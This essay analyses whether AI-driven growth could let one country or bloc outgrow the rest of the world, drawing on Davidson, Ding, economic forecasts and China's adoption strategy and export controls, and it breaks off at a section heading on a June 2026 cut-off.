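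Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do mental and physical work. At present, a country that gets richer can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. With capable robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. If technology stood still, this would bring fast but steady growth. However, the growing AI workforce would also do research, so each generation of robots could build the next one sooner. The argument therefore depends on advanced robots as well as AGI. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

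A simple formula describes this kind of growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The table uses k = 0.001 a year and two blocs that don't trade with each other.

| Year | Larger bloc: output and growth rate | Smaller bloc: output and growth rate | Larger bloc's share |
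|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, growing at 6% | 40, growing at 4% | 60% |
| 5 | 86, growing at 8.6% | 50, growing at 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 150, growing at 15% | 67, growing at 6.7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600, growing at 60% | 100, growing at 10% | 86% |

The smaller bloc follows the same path as the larger one, always eight years and four months behind. The delay makes little difference to their relative output at first, but near the end of the path output changes enormously in eight years. In a similar example from Davidson, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 per cent a year. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, its economy is 128 times the size of the other's.

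The formula can't hold forever, because it gives the larger bloc infinite output after 16 years and eight months. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or useful discoveries before then. Growth would slow, and the smaller bloc could start to catch up. The balance of power would then depend on how far apart the two were when growth slowed and what the leader had done with its advantage.

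### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

Countries that trade with one another also share machines, materials and inventions, so Davidson thinks the size of the trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded together without it, they would outgrow it. Under the same formula, their output would grow from 75 to 750 in 12 years, while that of the United States would grow from 25 to 36, less than 5 per cent of the total. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

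On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50 per cent of world output. Australia produces only 1.5 per cent, but the group could lose its majority if Australia left.

AI might also lift a single country above the threshold. Davidson compares this with Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between the two would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce over 70 per cent of world output. With the same relative growth, China would go from about a fifth of world output, by Davidson's estimate, to two thirds.

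The comparison shows that a country's relative size can change this much, but it is little help in judging how fast. Britain took four centuries, over half of them before it industrialised, and grew faster than the rest of the world by only about 0.5 per cent a year on average. To make the same relative gain in ten years, the United States would have to outgrow everyone else by 23 per cent a year. Britain also never came close to producing half the world's output.

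### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country can make advanced chips by itself. American chip production depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of ASML's work if it lost access to them. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent afterwards, so it could recover and then pull away. It might never have to end trade, because a country that would pull ahead without trade can demand terms that keep it ahead. The leader could also move its supply chains home gradually.

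The damage from a break depends heavily on when it happens. In the formula, an economy that loses two thirds of its output takes 2/g years to recover, where g is its growth rate before the loss. That is 33 years at 6 per cent growth and two years at 100 per cent. A real economy would probably rebuild familiar industries faster, but a leader would still have good reason to wait until growth was very fast. Waiting would give its rivals more time to copy its technology.

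Foreign suppliers could use their bargaining power too. Discussing the argument with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for a second AI developer to catch up. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or outbidding it for parts. Davidson replied that rebuilding ASML's factories from parts would still take many months, because the factories contain parts that took its suppliers many years to produce.

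### Copying by countries that are behind

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader worked hard to discover. Such copying helped Japan and then China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a chart showing how performance improved with more computing per answer. Davidson thinks this chart alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign customers can also train their own models on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, a technique called distillation, and take apart any robot they can buy.

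Companies in the leading country will want to sell new technology abroad even when the sales reduce their country's share of world output. Suppose the leader's output is 60 and everyone else's is 40, and foreign sales of a new technology add 3 to the leader's output and 4 to the others'. The leader is richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 60 to 59 per cent. A government that cared only about its share would have to ban these sales and keep banning profitable deals across the whole economy.

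Much of the new industry might be built abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Workers in a German factory could follow instructions from American AI to build robots, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the gains. The German government could also tax the factories, no matter who owned them.

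Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might try this. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. Shutting out other democracies too would make everyone poorer, including Americans, and would conflict with many Americans' values.

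### Whether a lead of months could be enough

Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter. Foreign engineers who take apart a new product work at human speed. If the leader's technology is advancing 100 times faster than normal, a six-month delay equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a copy is obsolete by the time it works. Leaks would also become rarer as AI replaced the human researchers who might talk to a spy. On this view, even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

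Davidson answers that other countries will have AI too, and it should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. Copiers also have an advantage because they start with clues. How much this helps depends on the quality of the followers' AI, and Davidson concedes that AI six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion might be too weak to help much. But progress from better software alone has to slow eventually, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would need to own more than half of the world's useful machinery by then.

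The two therefore disagree mainly about how quickly robots and factories could multiply. Suppose the leader has six months to match everyone else's combined stock of machinery, which stays the same. If it starts with a quarter of the world's machinery, it has to triple its stock, doubling it in less than four months. If it starts with 1 per cent, it has to double its stock about every four weeks. Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI is one doubling a year, which would raise a leader's share from 25 to only 32 per cent in six months. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 5 but less than 50 per cent chance that superintelligent AI could, within three months, develop something that multiplies much faster, such as tiny self-copying machines.

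Even Davidson's slower figure is far faster than recent growth, with national economies taking about 30 years to double. There is little direct evidence for either estimate, because nobody has built an economy that runs on robots. A useful early sign would be how long a largely automated factory takes to produce the equipment for another one.

Davidson applies the same arithmetic to a hypothetical company that has a monopoly on frontier AI, buys $1 trillion of machinery, and has nine months before competitors catch up. If the machinery doubles every month, the company ends with $512 trillion of it, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If it doubles once a year, the company ends with $1.7 trillion. Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company will outgrow the rest of the world, partly because its own government would have strong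 security reasons to step in.

### Who would be excluded next

A country invited to join a dominant bloc might worry that other members would later exclude it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expect this might refuse to exclude anyone.

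They might also take the risk, as people who stage coups do. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make promises they couldn't later break. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

This answer works well for a single country but less well for an American-led bloc. On Davidson's figures, the United States would account for almost half of the bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, a small further gain would allow the United States to outgrow its allies too. The allies would be safer if they kept control of something the United States could not easily replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML.

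### Resources in space

When the country leading in technology has little left to discover, others can catch up and its share of world output will fall again. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might increase its output a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

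If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the resources in space, its temporary lead would become permanent. A country with, say, 60 per cent of output could gain dominance from space alone only if being first let it take nearly everything. Davidson doesn't try to settle whether it would. Other countries would have reason to resist if they saw this coming, and they could do so more effectively before the leader pulled away. Space projects on this scale are very unlikely by 2036 unless growth has already accelerated enormously.

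### A second Great Divergence

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January report from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI will cause another one. It leaves out AGI, so it doesn't test Davidson's argument. The council finds that the United States ranks first on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third.

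Those measures don't show how much faster any country will grow, but the council's figures for Europe show that a modest difference in growth can greatly change a region's share of world output. The EU's share fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. This happened without anyone cutting Europe off from trade, because its economy grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world's.

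The evidence that the United States is leaving other advanced economies behind is mixed. Seven countries had models among the world's best 200 in late 2025, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. The poorest countries are in a much weaker position, with less than 1 per cent of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, partly because they lack electricity. One of the council's sources, a study by Alonso and colleagues, estimates that AI could raise American output by 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. If AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, the gain is largest and countries diverge. A second divergence could therefore separate rich countries from poor ones without making any one country dominant.

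The council also describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. It resembles the trading bloc Davidson has in mind. The economies of Pax Silica's members grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between late 2022 and late 2025, against 1.1 per cent for the G7 group of large advanced economies. This is weak evidence about the effect of the partnership or AI, since the figures cover years before members such as Qatar had joined.

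The Trump administration seeks dominance partly by exporting American technology. Exports bring revenue and make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they also help those countries grow and learn. Davidson's route to dominance would require Washington to hold back many of the sales it now promotes.

### How much economists expect AI to add to growth

The council reports estimates that AI could raise GDP by from 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Most of these estimates are for the total effect after about ten years, but the economist Robin Hanson's 45 per cent is an annual growth rate in a world where AI can do all human work. An economy growing at that rate would be 41 times as large after a decade. In its April version of the table, the White House replaced Hanson's figure with a note.

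*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) converts the forecasts to yearly figures. They include forecasts from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, the economists Korinek and Suh, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, Epoch AI, the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Some are for productivity and others for GDP, so small differences between them mean little.

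| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | +0.07 points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | +0.15 points | Firms adopt AI about as fast as earlier technologies |
| OECD, 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3 points in the US and UK | Wide adoption in knowledge-intensive services such as finance |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | +1.5 points | Widespread adoption, but no robots |
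| BIS, 2024 | +2.5 points | Higher productivity also increases investment |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Total growth of about 18% | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Total growth of 30% by 2035 | Vast investment in compute automates most tasks |

The OECD projects gains up to 50 per cent smaller in several other G7 countries, because of their mix of industries and how quickly it assumes they will adopt AI.

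Acemoglu starts from estimates that AI could affect 20 per cent of American work tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, within ten years. AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs on each automated task. Since wages are only part of total costs, productivity rises by no more than 0.71 per cent over the decade. Korinek and Suh instead model AI taking on harder and harder tasks until none are left for people. Their growth rate is about 250 times Acemoglu's yearly figure.

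AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range to disputes over whether AI can learn work where success is hard to measure, such as teaching or diagnosis; whether regulation and habit will slow its adoption; and whether it can automate discovery. Davidson's argument depends most on AI automating discovery. A technology that only makes existing work cheaper raises output once, and then growth returns to its old rate. If AI also produces new ideas faster than good ideas become harder to find, growth can keep accelerating.

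In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics. AI adoption was below 10 per cent in most American sectors, and patents per researcher showed no clear rise. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This is evidence against the sceptics, but it covers one company's software research, not factories or laboratories in general. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, didn't personally expect the 30 per cent growth shown in the model to happen within ten years.

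AI-related spending raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and the council argues that this already makes the lowest forecasts look wrong. But the figure doesn't refute Acemoglu's forecast, because it counts the building of data centres and he was forecasting the gain from using them.

### National shares in 2036

Equal growth leaves shares unchanged, so the following calculation varies only the gap between American growth and everyone else's. It starts with the United States at 25 per cent of world output and assumes that every other country grows by 2.5 per cent a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026, and Statistics Times' *projected world gdp ranking* (2026) puts the American economy $11.2 trillion ahead of China's, which implies a Chinese share of about 16 per cent.

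| Growth gap | American growth | US share in 2036 | China's share | All others | Time for the US to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.5 points | 3% | 26% | 16% | 58% | Over 200 years |
| Middle, 2.5 points | 5% | 30% | 15% | 55% | About 46 years |
| High, 15.5 points | 18% | 58% | 9% | 33% | About 8 years |

The low gap is roughly what the OECD's forecasts imply between the United States and slower adopters. The middle gap assumes that the United States gets the whole BIS gain and other countries get none. The high gap applies Korinek and Suh's growth rate to the United States immediately, long before their 20-year path to full automation would end. If China led instead, its share would rise from 16 per cent to about 17, 20 or 44 per cent, depending on the gap.

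The United States passes Davidson's threshold by 2036 only with the high gap, and only if other countries gain almost nothing from AI. If they grew by 10 per cent a year while the United States grew by 18, the American share of world output would reach 40 per cent. Smaller gaps still matter because, if world output keeps growing at the pace the IMF projects to 2031, one percentage point of it will be worth about $2 trillion a year in 2036.

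China's economy is also growing faster than America's. Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* gives 2026 growth forecasts of 4.6 per cent for China and 2.3 per cent for the United States. If those rates lasted ten years, the American economy would go from 56 per cent larger than China's to 25 per cent larger, at constant prices and exchange rates. To keep that lead from shrinking, AI would have to add about 2.3 percentage points more to annual growth in America than in China. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy is already larger than America's.

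Growth has become more concentrated in 2026. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95 per cent of global growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF attributes the change to both AI demand and a war that has disrupted oil and gas supplies. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so some of their spending raises incomes in the countries that make this equipment.

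The high case would be easy to recognise, because American growth of 18 per cent would raise the country's share of world output by almost three points in the first year, more than in the whole decade of the low case. By comparison, the IMF expects American growth of 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027.

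## A slower contest decided by adoption, and China's strategy

If other countries can match each new AI model within months, no country has a lasting lead. Power then goes to the countries whose firms, public services and armed forces use AI most widely. This scenario assumes that adopting AI takes years, so a head start of a few months matters little.

Suppose country A has the best models. They raise productivity by 10 per cent in the firms that use them, but those firms produce only a fifth of A's output. Country B's models are weaker and raise productivity by 7 per cent, but firms producing half of B's output use them.

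- A's output rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent.
- B's output rises by 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 per cent.

Country A could catch up by spreading its models to 35 per cent of its economy. If it relied on better models alone, those models would have to raise productivity by 17.5 per cent.

But B's advantage is only 1.5 per cent of output, and B gains it only once. If A were the United States and B were China, China's economy would grow from about 64 to 65 per cent of the size of America's. China gains more than that in one year at the two countries' 2026 growth rates. Adoption can decide a contest between great powers only if the gains are much larger than in this example or continue for decades.

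### Ding's theory of technology and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that such gains have decided earlier contests. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other technologies more valuable. Ding thinks a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whereas an older theory holds that it rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. To spread the technology, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each trade, and therefore schools and colleges that train them.

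His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's mechanics' institutes taught practical engineering to many people in evening lectures, and machinery spread across British industry. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics but never overtook the United States, as many people had expected it to. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely and quickly through the American economy, helped by the growth of computer science degrees. He also tests the link between software skills and computerisation in a larger group of countries.

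The Japanese case is the most useful of these, because the two theories predict different results. It is also the one that critics dispute most. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, whatever it did with computers. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match the size of its economy. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 per cent. He measures power by efficiency as well as size, because a state with a huge population has to spend much of its income on welfare and domestic security.

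This is a good defence of the Japanese case, but it doesn't answer Kang's point about China. A country that can become the largest economy while still much less efficient has more room for error than Japan had. Kang also cites Ding's own book, which attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to higher productivity rather than more workers and machines. If that is right, China has already shown that it can absorb foreign technology on a vast scale.

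Daniel Drezner objects that a new technology can take decades to raise productivity, so a government may learn that it has lost only long after it could have responded. He also says the book pays little attention to politics, although adoption creates losers who may try to block it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which schools and institutions will work, because otherwise readers could credit success to whatever the winner happened to have. Ding concedes that he does not. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demand for skills, which would favour the United States, but he leaves the question to later research.

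### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar argument about AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal because they expect people to shape it and remain in control of it, and they expect its effects on the economy to take decades. They do not mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

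"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors while they kept layouts designed for a single steam engine. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model today faces similar delays because it has to test the model, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

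Progress in 2026 is evidence against the idea that invention itself will be slow. The British hacking tests showed a large jump in AI's ability within months, and if METR is right about Anthropic's pace, AI is already easing one of the limits on how fast invention can go.

There is much less evidence that the later steps have sped up. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear in American productivity. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* cites this remark and a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which only 7 per cent made significant use of AI and 27 per cent did not use it. Firms most often blamed a lack of skills, as Ding's theory would predict. But the survey and Powell's remark came before the strongest models of 2026, so they cannot show whether firms are adopting those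 models faster.

The argument that adoption will decide the contest applies poorly to hacking. A bank has to reorganise before AI makes it more productive, but an intelligence agency can break into that bank with a small team and a few hundred dollars of model use, whether or not the bank has adopted AI. The same is true of code-breaking. Espionage and cyberattack could therefore change suddenly even if AI spreads slowly through the economy.

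Other military uses probably resemble the bank. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, Ding writes that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

### Which countries use AI most

Surveys of AI use in the United States and China contradict one another, partly because they count different things. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, collects three of them.

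| Survey | Who uses AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 57% | 56% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use it for work | 15% | 25% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | 26.3% | 15.4% |

(McKinsey's figures are for North America and Greater China.)

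Microsoft's estimates, the newest that cover both countries, imply about 58 million users in the United States and 150 million in China. The percentage of people who use AI better indicates how much it might raise output per worker, while the number of users matters more to companies that want customers and data.

Neither the United States nor China leads the world in AI adoption. Microsoft found that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, both above 60 per cent, after years of spending on fast internet and digital training. The United States came 24th, even though its companies built most of the leading models. CFR concludes that how widely a country uses AI is fairly independent of whether it develops the technology.

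These surveys count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who has automated an accounts department, so they are a poor measure of productivity. Two other measures are closer to what Ding has in mind, and China trails the United States on one and leads on the other. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing, which firms usually need to run AI across many offices, at half the American rate. Ding calls this China's "diffusion deficit". But China had 2,027,200 industrial robots at work in 2024, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers can add AI more easily than one that has none.

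China is probably ahead in using AI in manufacturing but behind in offices, where current language models are most useful. The common claim that China is ahead in AI adoption is therefore too broad.

### Is China pursuing AGI?

A country that expects a long contest over adoption has less reason to race for AGI. CNAS considers four ways to interpret China's aims and describes the country's approach as a messy, still developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

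Other analysts disagree over which part of that mix matters most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology, not AGI. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes a programme that runs from chips to applications. But the heads of Chinese AI laboratories talk openly about AGI, as High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) points out, so a company can pursue AGI while officials are mainly interested in using AI in factories and hospitals.

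The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese state wants both AI adoption and frontier research. Local governments began AGI projects in 2020, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. According to the paper, adoption brings money and political support, and frontier research makes China independent of foreign technology.

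Xinhua, the state news agency, put two instructions in its headline on that Politburo session, to persist in self-reliance and to emphasise applications, and an analyst can quote either one. Official documents are better evidence of what Beijing tells its officials to do than of what its leaders privately expect, and a government that hoped to reach AGI first would have reasons not to announce it.

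Some Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. They expect to reach it through "embodied AI", in which robots and self-driving cars learn by acting in the physical world. American Affairs notes that recent national plans, including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, mention embodied AI, but judges that the most influential Chinese view treats AI as something like electricity. If the embodied approach works, China's factories could help the country reach the frontier of AI as well as raise its output. The approach has not yet produced a system that rivals the best language models at general intellectual work.

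Chinese scholars tend to see the United States as the country that is racing. Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, traces a strategy of American leadership in AGI through successive presidential orders, and treats the huge Stargate data centre project as the basis for the next generation of general models. In a collection by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Lu calls the two countries' paths to AGI divergent. Xiao and Sun argue in their essays for cooperation, Xiao on safety in particular. These scholars often take part in unofficial talks with Americans and have reason to present China as restrained, but they describe American policy in terms close to the White House's own language about winning a race.

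### AI Plus and the factory floor

The clearest statement of China's adoption policy is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets measure use, not the ability of models:

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70% penetration of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications |
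| 2030 | More than 90% penetration, with AI an important source of growth |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

A target like this can speed up adoption, but it can also produce misleading statistics. Victor Seow, a historian of technology and another of Ding's reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. A local official who has to report 70 per cent by 2027 may count every factory that has installed a chatbot, whether or not anyone uses it.

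The plan suits China's economy in one respect. Manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of Chinese output and about a tenth of American output. If AI raised factory productivity by 10 per cent in both countries, it would add 2.5 per cent to China's output and 1 per cent to America's. If the same increase came in finance, law and software instead, the United States would gain more. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* similarly contrasts American strength in software and AI agents with Chinese strength in physical AI. China's workforce is also shrinking, which makes automating factory work more valuable.

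Subsidies drive much of this investment, but they have drawbacks. According to CSIS, Beijing usually supports whole industries rather than single firms, so many companies enter and compete until little profit is left. Profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, even as the industry became a world leader. About a third of subsidised industries receive support for only one year, which discourages investors from making decade-long plans. AI may follow the same course, with competition making products cheap and leaving little profit for the firms that make them.

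China's government also wants AI to flourish without putting people out of work. In a news story about that aim, quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Ruby Scanlon of CNAS said the government "was really pushing this diffusion agenda". If officials protect jobs by discouraging layoffs, firms will gain less from each system they install. Drezner found this kind of politics missing from Ding's theory.

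### Open-weight models and cheap exports

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which suits a company or government that can't afford American services or doesn't want to depend on them. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Tess deBlanc-Knowles thinks free models and ready-made applications could win China a large share of the world market, while Washington promotes complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026, *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*).

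It is less clear how much power this brings China. If a Brazilian hospital runs Alibaba's Qwen model on American chips, Brazil gets a better hospital and Nvidia gets paid, but Alibaba may earn nothing. China could still benefit if the hospital's engineers learn Chinese tools and later buy Chinese cloud services or medical devices that work with them. But in Ding's account, the main gain from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that uses it, and American firms use Chinese models too. Some of the American adoption measured in surveys therefore depends on Chinese models.

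Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of chips, because foreign customers can download a model and run it on their own hardware instead of the provider's. With about a tenth of the world's compute, China could not serve the world from its own data centres, but its models can still spread.

Physical products are a more familiar way to make money. China already sells cheap electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels abroad, and it could sell robots and factory systems with AI built in. Buyers would then depend on the Chinese manufacturer for parts and updates. Such sales bring more influence than a free download because the manufacturer can withhold them.

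### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, meaning that exporting them would require a government licence.

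| Proposed rule | AI technologies it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defence or critical information infrastructure |
| Restriction | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; some designs for AI processors and memory chips |

The draft names no models, but Chan Ho-him (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, which may be why the ministries added the second test.

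The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have needed advance registration since the day the ministries published the draft, even though the list is not yet final.

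The commerce ministry cited national security, the prevention of misuse and human control of AI as its reasons, and Yicai Global calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country. Whatever the motive, the proposal would let Beijing decide for the first time whether foreigners can download the largest Chinese models. If licences became hard to get, foreign users would have to rely on online services instead of copies they control, at least for the newest systems. That would give China leverage, because a Chinese company can cut off an online service within minutes, while nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. But China would also need far more compute to run those services, and countries that chose Chinese models to be independent would have less reason to stay with them.

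The proposal is also evidence in the dispute over China's aims. A government that cared only about adoption would have little reason to hold back its strongest models. By singling out models with world-leading abilities, Beijing treats frontier capability as worth guarding, which fits Jamestown's view that it wants both that and wide adoption. The exemptions suggest that it wants to protect its strongest models without giving up the worldwide spread of its open ones.

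### If AI automates research

The main objection to this scenario is that AI may soon improve itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says it is reasonable to predict that America's lead in automated research will soon exceed any Chinese lead in diffusion, but adds that Chinese researchers have their own plans for self-improving AI. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls and stopping distillation, and that such a lead would be enormously valuable by 2028. Anthropic sells frontier AI and would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, though this doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

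The opening example shows how fast AI would have to improve for A's better models to outweigh B's wider use. Suppose that A still uses AI in a fifth of its economy and B in half, and that B's models are L months behind A's. If the productivity gain from the best models doubles every D months, A's gain from each use is 2^(L/D) times B's. B uses AI 2.5 times as widely, so A comes out ahead only if 2^(L/D) is greater than 2.5.

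| B's lag | A gains more if the benefit of AI doubles at least every |
|---|---|
| 7 months, China's average since 2023 | 5 months |
| 12 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 18 months |

With today's lag, the country that adopts more widely wins unless the benefits grow extraordinarily fast. With the lead that Anthropic wants, the frontier country would win even if the benefits grew much more slowly. Productivity gains can't keep doubling for long, since a 10 per cent gain becomes 80 per cent after three doublings, but a few doublings at the right time might decide a contest. Automated research could also both lengthen the lag and shorten the doubling time.

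AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* gives two reasons to doubt that any lead will last: Chinese laboratories stay only months behind at a fraction of the cost, and even many optimistic researchers have become sceptical of a runaway advance. The first still holds on average. The forecasts of November 2026 count against the second, because they have AI surpassing the best human researchers in 2027.

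Ding accepts that self-improving AI could be different from past technologies but thinks organisations would still hold it back. He cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers had AI write all the code for a product. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, and their job changed from writing software to designing the conditions in which AI agents could write it. He doubts that an entire economy or army could make such changes quickly.

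The example is fair evidence about the AI of early 2026, but it may not apply to a much better system. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers instead of relying on them to learn to use it. A company that buys an electric motor has to train people to use it, but a sufficiently capable AI might itself study the business, rewrite the software and supervise the change. Such a system would also weaken Ding's case for training many engineers, and with it much of the advantage he sees in American universities.

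Even then, adoption would still matter. A country would need enough chips to run the new systems across its economy, permission from regulators and owners, and factories to build what the systems designed. China is short of chips but has more factories than any other country. Ding also warns that, if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls could give China time to build its own advanced chip industry before the contest is decided.

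## Four futures for countries outside the United States and China

A country that hopes to gain by adopting AI rather than inventing it needs access to it. Until June 2026, most governments could assume that they only had to pay for it. The US government had restricted foreign sales of chips, but it had never cut foreigners off from an American model.

### The cut-off of June 2026

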